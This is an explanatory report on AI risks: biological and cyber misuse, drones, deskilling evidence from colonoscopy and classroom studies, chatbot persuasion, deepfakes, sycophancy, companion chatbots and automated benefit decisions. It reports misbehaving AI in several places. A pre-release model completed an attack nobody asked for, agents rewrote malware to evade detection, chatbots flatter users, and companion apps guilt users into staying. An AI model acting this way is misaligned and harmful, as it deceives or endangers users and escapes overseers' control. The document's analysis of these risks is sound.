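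Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would reach it. The definition has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, but now a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar, and outsiders will find it hard to check whether a model is close. MCNAIR, which reviewed the evidence on Mythos 5.1, criticises Anthropic's dependence on labour-intensive tests with people and believes the company's newest automated CB-2 test dates from May.

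The evidence of actual misuse points more towards professional researchers than beginners. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* describes five cases in which users sought help with research that could support biological weapons, several of them with links to state or military institutes. All the research could also have had legitimate uses, such as vaccines or painkillers. One user produced a complete grant application in about an hour. In another case, Anthropic's filter blocked the request, but the platform the user was on automatically passed rejected requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic says the cases don't make a biological threat imminent.

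Experts disagree about how soon that might change. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, according to Enikos in the *New York Times*. He is more concerned about models trained directly on biological data. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute have already used such models to design working viruses, though these infect bacteria, not people. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told *The Irish Times* that within the next year he expects a leap in biological capability and potentially a bioweapon incident on a societal scale.

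### Cyberattacks

A cyberattack has few physical steps. Beyond a computer, the attacker mostly needs knowledge and labour, which AI can supply. Evidence of real attacks is therefore much easier to find than it is for weapons that require more physical work.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign. The AI carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to AI CERTs, which adds that outsiders have done little to verify the account. By September 2026, Anthropic reported that every kind of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was using a similar method. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the AI had stolen.

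One Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations. Whenever security software recognised its malware, AI agents altered the code until the software no longer detected it. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. They also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, which, if true, would give data thieves some power over physical equipment.

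According to CyberScoop, the report shows that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. Anthropic's study of 832 accounts it banned over a year supports this. Anthropic concludes that high-risk attackers now differ from the others in how well they coordinate AI agents and tools. States still have other advantages, such as human spies and protection from arrest. Anthropic sees only its own users and chose the most notable cases for its report, so the cases don't show how common such attacks are.

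Tests of newer models suggest that attackers could do more. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability. In simulations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version with its cyber safeguards switched off completed one type of network attack far more often than an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked for that attack, so the result also bears on loss of control. A simulation can show that a model can link the steps of an attack, but it gives little idea of how often the attack would work against a company whose staff notice and respond.

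### Drones outside state control

Cheap drones are a separate worry because the knowledge and materials needed to use them as weapons are easy to get. During the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, the Islamic State group dropped explosives from commercial drones. Such groups have needed a pilot for each drone and a radio link that the other side can jam. Software that finds and follows a target could remove both limits. A few people could then launch many drones at once, just as AI could let a plotter stage a coup with few soldiers.

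So far there is more evidence of interest in the technology than of its use. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists conventional weapons work among the misuse that Anthropic stopped. The Russian espionage group, which was linked to a state, stole a manufacturer's complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. Others could copy the technology once it has leaked. Neither case involved a rogue group flying drones that choose their own targets.

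Martin ranks autonomous drones as a risk for the intermediate term, after cyberattacks and biological weapons. Unlike a disease, a drone attack doesn't spread by itself, so a small group would need many drones to cause a catastrophe. Such a group could do more damage by killing a head of state or crippling a power grid. Drones that select targets can choose the wrong ones, which is already a concern in the military use of AI.

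Martin thinks the greatest danger in this area is war between states. Each side may believe that the first to develop advanced AI will win everything, automated systems may misread a crisis, and AI may speed up the invention of new weapons. He rates such a war as highly severe and moderately plausible, but these ratings are first impressions, and he doesn't claim rigorous evidence for them.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

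Boaz Barak argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies earn money from new features, while a security flaw costs them nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then the victims often pay. If AI makes programming very cheap, companies no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. Barak cites Donald Knuth's typesetting program TeX to show what effort can achieve. It is nearly free of bugs because Knuth stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected errors since. AI could also do the work of the round-the-clock security staff that a small hospital can't afford. Eventually, it might help prove mathematically that widely used programs do what they should.

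Mozilla has already spent the year using successive Claude models to find flaws in its Firefox browser. One of its engineers told Help Net Security that each round has left fewer and subtler flaws (*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

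But the same engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. Firefox evidently still had many flaws that the earlier model had missed, and an attacker with the newest model might have found them first. A fix also protects only those who install it, and Anthropic describes criminals racing to attack systems whose owners haven't. Defenders who learned to recognise an attack used to force the attacker to spend weeks rebuilding it, but the Russian group's self-repairing malware takes away that advantage. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, though it says the faster cycle works "at least in theory".

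Barak accepts that this could happen in the short run, because attackers may adopt AI sooner than defenders. The disagreement is mostly about how long that period lasts and who suffers during it. A town council running old software lacks the skilled staff and early access to the best models that Mozilla and Anthropic have. Barak therefore wants companies and governments to put at least as much effort into equipping defenders as into blocking attackers.

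He also argues more generally that if intelligence increases with computing power, and responsible people control most of that power, they should be able to out-think attackers in many fields. However, attackers can steal access to computing power. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a victim's AI account for about three weeks to attack other organisations. More intelligence also doesn't help defenders who can't act on what they know in time.

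This last problem is worse in biology, where Barak is less sure whether AI favours attackers or defenders. Physical obstacles make biological attacks rare, but he thinks that a lack of information protects people more against biological weapons than against chemical or nuclear ones, because the materials and equipment may be within reach of many potential attackers. Defenders face physical obstacles too. AI might design a vaccine in days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and deliver it to millions, whereas a software company can send out a fix overnight. AI could also make the most capable attackers even more capable. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to try out far more biological designs than before.

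Barak thinks refusals by AI models only delay people who want advice on making biological weapons, because openly available models keep improving and nobody will be able to block access to that advice forever. He would use the delay to build systems that detect outbreaks early, produce vaccines quickly and supply better protective equipment, all of which would also help in a natural pandemic. Britain has begun to fund such work. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the country's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The money is meant to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon.

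Barak also wants suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA more closely, and the United States imposed new rules on such orders in the autumn of 2026. Screening makes materials harder to get, so it hinders a lone attacker no matter how much he has learned from AI, but it would do little against a state that can make its own materials.

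## Loss of human skill when AI does the work

Deskilling is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because AI does the work. It concerns what people can do without AI, whereas the laboratory trials on biological weapons measured what novices could do with its help. Deskilling can happen without anyone misusing the AI or losing control of it, so doctors, students and programmers could be losing skills while using ordinary products as intended.

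### Three cases, and harmless delegation

An expert's skill can decay for lack of practice. A novice may never acquire the skill, because AI does the exercises that would have taught it. If experts retire and their successors learned the job with AI, a profession can lose the people who could check the AI's work, even if no individual's skill has declined.

Some writers use the word more narrowly. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, applies it only to skills a person once had. But a patient is no better off with a doctor who never learned to spot a tumour than with one who has forgotten how.

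*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives an exact definition of deskilling in decision-making. It compares how well people decide without an algorithm after a period of using it with how well they would have decided if they had never used it. If the difference is negative, the algorithm has deskilled them. Suppose a trainee can spot 60% of fractures today and, after a year of working with AI, spots 65% without it. If a year of ordinary practice would have brought her to 75%, the AI has left her ten percentage points worse off, though comparing her results before and after would show only an improvement.

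Losing a skill is harmful if people still need it when the AI fails. An AI can fail by being unavailable or by giving a wrong answer that somebody has to notice. Some lost skills are no longer needed, such as starting a car with a hand crank. Someone who has forgotten how to format a bibliography loses an afternoon if the software breaks, but a doctor who relies on AI to find tumours may not know that it has missed one.

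### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

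Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Romańczyk told Rogelberg (2025), a reporter at *Fortune*, that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance on AI.

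Other things changed at the same time, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates had been partly luck. But more of the later patients were men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

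*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats a further objection, that two other measures did not decline significantly, as would be expected if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is weaker than it looks. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a proportional drop similar to the main result's, and narrowly missed statistical significance. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't decline at all, but they were so rare, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, that the study could easily have missed a drop of one fifth.

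Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which a doctor can record without waiting for a laboratory, so the levels in the table aren't comparable between the countries.

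| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's performance without AI changed significantly between the start and the end. The apparent rise among the inexperienced doctors nearly disappears after adjusting for which of them did most of the final colonoscopies. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower at the end, with a 95% range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish estimate of 31% lower falls outside that range, so a lasting loss that large looks unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

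Pedersen and his co-authors, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore be temporary. A doctor who has AI on Monday may search less carefully without it on Tuesday. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, but it would still be bad for the patients seen that day. Or the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI, since it didn't improve their results and some found its sound signal disturbing.

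A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in doctors' performance in colonoscopies without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single centre and that some of the researchers had developed the AI. Doctors can also improve over three years for reasons other than AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, identifies only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that doctors perform worse without AI after using it. Nobody has replicated that study so far.

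### Students and programmers

The evidence about novices is stronger, because researchers can assign them at random to learn with or without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, it covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised without AI, and others had a chatbot based on GPT-4.

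KQED reports that students who practiced with the chatbot solved 48% more problems correctly but then scored 17% worse on a test without it. The 17% is relative, so a student who would have scored 60 after practicing without the chatbot would have scored about 50 after practicing with it. Bastani and colleagues think students used the chatbot as a crutch.

The Turkish experiment covered one subject at one school and didn't follow students for years. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026, analyses 3.2 million interactions with an online tutoring system over ten years. According to *PAUSE* (2026), the time students spent on problems that AI can easily solve fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, and they did worse on later questions that they answered under supervision. FutureEd cautions that the paper hasn't yet been peer reviewed. The study didn't assign students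 at random, but its result agrees with the Turkish experiment and suggests that the loss can last.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller trial, run through a research programme at Anthropic. The researchers gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

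The AI group averaged about 50% and the other group about 65%. (Anthropic's summary gives 67% for the second group, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points.) The AI group wasn't significantly faster either, taking about 23 minutes compared with 25, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

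| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

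The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. Those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn, so the table doesn't prove that others would score higher by copying them.

The trial also tested a narrow skill. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and learning less about the Trio library in an hour didn't make them worse programmers. They didn't need Trio for their jobs, and someone who did might have paid more attention. Shen and Tamkin plausibly expect a larger loss with AI agents that write whole programs, because people then do even less themselves, but they didn't test this.

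### Effort, errors and brain activity

People build skill by trying something, getting it wrong and working out why. An assistant that supplies the answer removes both the attempt and the mistake. In the programming trial, the typical participant without AI ran into three errors and the typical AI user into one. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works, and the gap between the groups was largest on the quiz questions about debugging. People who typed out the AI's code by hand learned no more than those who pasted it, so the AI users learned less because they had skipped the thinking.

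A logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) supports this explanation. When the researchers made it cheaper to ask for AI help, people asked more often. Those who had asked did worse once the help was gone, though weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask. Performance without help depended more on how much people had kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they had asked.

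AI can change which skills people practise at work. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a survey in which office workers who often used AI reported less mental effort and a shift from "doing" to "overseeing". Overseeing is also a skill, but people usually learn to judge work by doing that kind of work themselves.

In the 2025 study that attracted the most attention, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical signals through the scalp, and found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in the ChatGPT group. These writers also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some of the effect lingered when they later wrote without help, and the researchers called it "cognitive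 debt".

Weaker brain activity during the task is not evidence of damage. Only the lingering effect bears on deskilling, and the evidence for it comes from the 18 people who returned for a final session. The study is a preprint, and Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise its small sample, EEG analysis and inconsistent reporting of results, and doubt that others could reproduce the analysis. Georgiou (2025), in *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers*, randomly assigned students to write with or without ChatGPT and found that the ChatGPT group reported less mental engagement. This agrees with the finding about effort but is not evidence of lasting harm. Of the four well-known studies, the EEG study is the weakest basis for claims about lost skill, while other experiments support the findings on mathematics and programming.

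### Hints instead of answers

If people lose skill because AI spares them the effort, an assistant that leaves the effort to the learner should do less harm. Bastani and colleagues tested this with a third group of students, whose chatbot gave hints but withheld the answer. These students solved 127% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, and the two groups scored about the same on the test.

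The hints prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice produced no measurable gain in learning. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), earlier research on assistants that hold back answers fits this pattern. In the programming trial, too, people who asked only about concepts scored no higher than the average for people without AI. Some evidence suggests that a tutor can do better. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which students learned more from an AI tutor than from active learning in class.

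The larger difficulty is getting people to use such assistants when a quicker one is available. When Shen and Tamkin piloted their trial, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. A student whose school provides such an assistant as a tutor can open an ordinary chatbot in another window. *Designing Against Deskilling* tried to change users' habits instead, and found that giving people feedback on how they were thinking led them to hand less of the work to AI.

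### Calculators, navigation and autopilots

People had similar worries about earlier tools, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* argues that research on those tools mostly points against a loss of skill. Calculators are the most reassuring case. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills. The exception was fourth grade, where heavy use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. Calculators may therefore do harm if pupils use them before learning the basics. A chatbot can also decide what to calculate, which a calculator leaves to the pupil.

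Satellite navigation may weaken drivers' spatial memory. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot reported in 2020 that drivers who had relied on it more over three years showed a steeper decline, though they retested only 13 people. Any such loss is mostly harmless, because most drivers whose navigation fails can stop and ask the way.

Pilots can't stop to ask for help when automation fails in flight. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their ability to handle the aircraft had held up fairly well despite years of automation. Many had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft without recognising what was happening, and all 228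 people on board died. Flying has nevertheless become much safer as automation has spread. Airlines preserve some of the skills that routine flights no longer exercise by making pilots rehearse failures in simulators, but few offices or schools do anything comparable.

The aviation record supports another objection, that total performance may rise even if people get worse on their own. In colonoscopy the gain is uncertain. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. But they suspect that doctors in such trials did worse than usual on their days without AI, which would make the AI look better than it is. In their own data, detection with AI was 25.3%, below the doctors' 28.4% before AI was introduced. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a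 study of 17,604 colonoscopies, found that detection rose by 2.2 points with AI, mainly for very small growths, with no gain for advanced adenomas.

Whether AI improves a hospital's overall detection rate depends on how often the hospital uses it. Suppose AI adds 2.2 points to the old Polish rate, bringing it to 30.6%, while detection without AI falls to 22.4%. The hospital then finds adenomas in more patients than before only if it uses AI in at least 74% of colonoscopies. If it uses AI every time, the lost skill matters only when the AI misses something the doctor would once have caught, and the 30.6% already accounts for those misses. This is a good argument for always using AI, but doing so makes the hospital dependent on a supplier and on the software working equally well for every patient.

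### Why the harm is easy to underrate

If the whole drop in detection in the Polish study was real, about 39 of those 648 patients had an adenoma missed that the same doctors would have found a few months earlier. The patients would not know, and the misses are so infrequent that only a statistical study can detect the harm. Any cancers would appear years later.

The people who lose the skill may not notice either. Students who had AI in the Turkish experiment overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The programmers judged their own learning more accurately. Those who used AI reported learning less than those who didn't, and some admitted they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. But they said so after a difficult task and a quiz, which most people never face at work.

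*AI as Teammate* argues that deskilling is the most visible way AI can go wrong in medical training, because a doctor's scores fall on tests she used to pass. This holds only as long as she is still tested without AI. A novice who never learned the skill has no earlier score for comparison. Companies that run AI systems have records of millions of conversations, but as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, these records don't show what users learned, while experiments that do measure learning have had at most about a thousand participants.

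A whole profession could lose the people who can check AI's work. This loss would take longest to appear, and none of these studies measures it. If a career lasts 35 years, a profession replaces about 3% of its members a year, so a decade after novices stopped learning a skill, around 70% of members would still have it. They would be the senior people who handle the hardest cases, and the profession would seem healthy. The Polish doctors had been practising for an average of almost 28 years. By the time a hospital found that its younger doctors couldn't catch the AI's mistakes, many of the people who could have taught them would have retired. In programming, the same loss would leave fewer people able to check the code AI systems write, which could also make it harder for humans to keep those systems under control.

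## Distorted beliefs, relationships and official decisions

AI can harm even people who have kept all their skills, by misleading them, flattering them or helping an official misjudge them. Social distortion is this damage to shared beliefs, relationships and the way institutions treat people. Sometimes a user intends the harm, as with a forged video, but much of it comes from products used as their makers intended.

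### How chatbots persuade

A chatbot persuades much as a well-informed person does, by giving facts and answering objections, but it can produce far more facts and answers per minute. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether this makes AI more persuasive than skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

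In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, without being told which, and gave a new rating. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human experts were 56 elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in a major international competition. They chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing, and the best could win £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

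| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

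The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. This finding rests on averages for only 13 groups, so it is weaker evidence than the result from the slowed-down AI. If it holds, an AI could be just as convincing with many false claims as with many true ones, though the true ones could leave voters better informed. Participants could also hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

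The main doubt is how much of this lasts outside an experiment. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. The participants had also agreed to talk for pay, whereas most voters would probably end the conversation.

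Suppose a campaign gets 2% of the electorate to spend 14 minutes with its chatbot, and each person's opinion moves by 12.9 points. Average opinion would then move by about 0.26 points that day, and after the same decay, 0.04 points of that shift would remain months later. That would matter only in an extremely close vote. But many people talk to chatbots every day, and it is an open question whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

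### Fabricated media and elections

AI has made it easier to fabricate a story but helps less with getting people to see and believe it, so propagandists look for someone with credibility to carry their material. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 made-up stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

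Readers can't count on chatbots to catch such material. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, found that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own.

The measured effects on elections have been smaller than many people feared. In the 2024 elections, campaigns and their opponents used deceptive deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people or events) less than researchers had expected, though *Generative Propaganda* (2025) lists several exceptions. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) ran a detector over 187,778 social media posts. It classed 5.9% of election images as deepfakes, which in this study means any AI-generated images, but most of these were harmless or non-political. Harmful ones attracted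 only 0.1% of all views on X. That figure doesn't show whether they changed votes, and the realistic fakes drew more engagement than the rest.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterms spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to an estimate in KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists concluded that the advertisements hadn't swayed voters, but that is a judgement, and the Republicans had other problems. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Trump acknowledged the war with Iran had probably cost them votes. Many of the advertisements were also openly absurd, including one that showed Democrats in Greek armour plotting inside a Trojan horse. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of what a realistic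 forgery could do in the last days of a campaign.

According to earlier research summarised in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), fakes may do more damage to trust than to any one candidate. Experts in Walker's *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (2026) worry that voters will start to doubt what is real. Guilty people can exploit that doubt by claiming that genuine evidence is fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

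Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support if the evidence against them was a written report, but not if it was a video. Video has since become much easier to fake, so people may trust it less now.

Fraudsters don't need a mass audience if they can reach and convince one employee who can move money. In January 2024, criminals used AI-generated participants in a video conference to get an employee of the engineering firm Arup to make transfers totaling $25 million. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) includes the case among the main deepfake incidents.

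### Why chatbots flatter

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Developers don't usually intend it, but a common training method encourages it. People compare two answers and choose the one they prefer, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people choose the more agreeable answer slightly more often than its quality justifies, the chatbot learns to agree.

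In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, examined comparisons of AI answers and found that people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users so heavily. The company said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

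Flattery from chatbots can affect how people treat each other. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. In experiments with about 1,600 people, some participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering replies became less willing to repair the relationship. The flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain the result.

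The same participants rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on user approval, or tracks which version people return to, therefore has a commercial reason to keep the harmful flattery.

However, the experiments measured people's intentions just after the conversation, so they don't show how many people never apologized or how many friendships ended. Also, some of the human advice came from strangers on an internet forum, who may be blunter than the friend a user would otherwise have asked.

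### Companion chatbots and the suicide lawsuits

Some people use chatbots for friendship or romance, and some companies design products for this. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people for four weeks as they used ChatGPT. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, and they socialized less with other people. But participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use. The features the researchers assigned at random, such as voice or text, made less difference.

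Other experiments suggest that the comfort is real but brief. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. But Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues found that a month of extensive use had no discernible benefit for psychological and social health, in trials with about 3,500 people published in December 2025. De Freitas also studied 1,200 farewells in popular companion apps and found that more than a third received a manipulative reply, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving.

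The most serious accusation is that chatbots have contributed to suicides. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, states as fact that chatbots have encouraged people to kill themselves, but the reports he links to include lawsuits in which this is only alleged. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, alleging that a chatbot had drawn him into an abusive emotional relationship. In May 2025 a judge let most of the case go ahead, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle it.

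The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies causing his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

A judge who refuses to dismiss a case has decided only that the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true, and a settlement usually ends the case before any court decides whether they are. Chat records can show what the software wrote to a teenager, but it is much harder to establish whether he would have lived if he had not used it.

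OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. Many would presumably have been suicidal without the chatbot, and it may have helped some of them. The estimate indicates how many people bad replies could affect, but it doesn't measure how many deaths they have caused.

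### Decisions about benefits and care

An error-prone system does more harm when the person meant to check its results simply accepts them, a habit known as automation bias. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people for fraud and is wrong about 100 of them. An official who studies every file and recognises 80% of the mistakes leaves 20 people wrongly accused. If she is too busy or too trusting to study more than one file in twenty, she leaves 96. If the system makes more mistakes about one ethnic group, that group will suffer most of the false accusations.

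The Dutch tax agency wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over childcare benefits, mostly in the 2010s, and ordered many of them to repay sums that ruined them. From 2013 it used a model to give applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that not having Dutch nationality raised the score and that officials received no explanation of why the model had flagged a family. The data protection authority ruled that the use of nationality was discriminatory and fined the agency €2.75 million. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and has since offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each.

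Officials used the model to help choose whom to check, but the harsh treatment that followed came largely from human decisions. Officials and judges read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, and investigators stopped payments to every client of a childcare agency they suspected.

Families of elderly patients sued UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment against doctors' advice, although 90% of the denials that patients challenged were reversed. UnitedHealth says the program is only a guide and isn't used to decide coverage. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed.

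The 90% applies only to denials that patients appealed, though people often mistakenly quote it as the program's error rate. The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals, of which 18 succeed, and the outcome of those appeals can't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be well below 90%. But an insurer loses little from wrongful denials when patients rarely appeal.

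A US Senate subcommittee found better evidence of a change. UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of the process. But these figures don't separate justified refusals from unjustified ones, or the effect of the software from that of a stricter policy.

### The strike on the school in Minab

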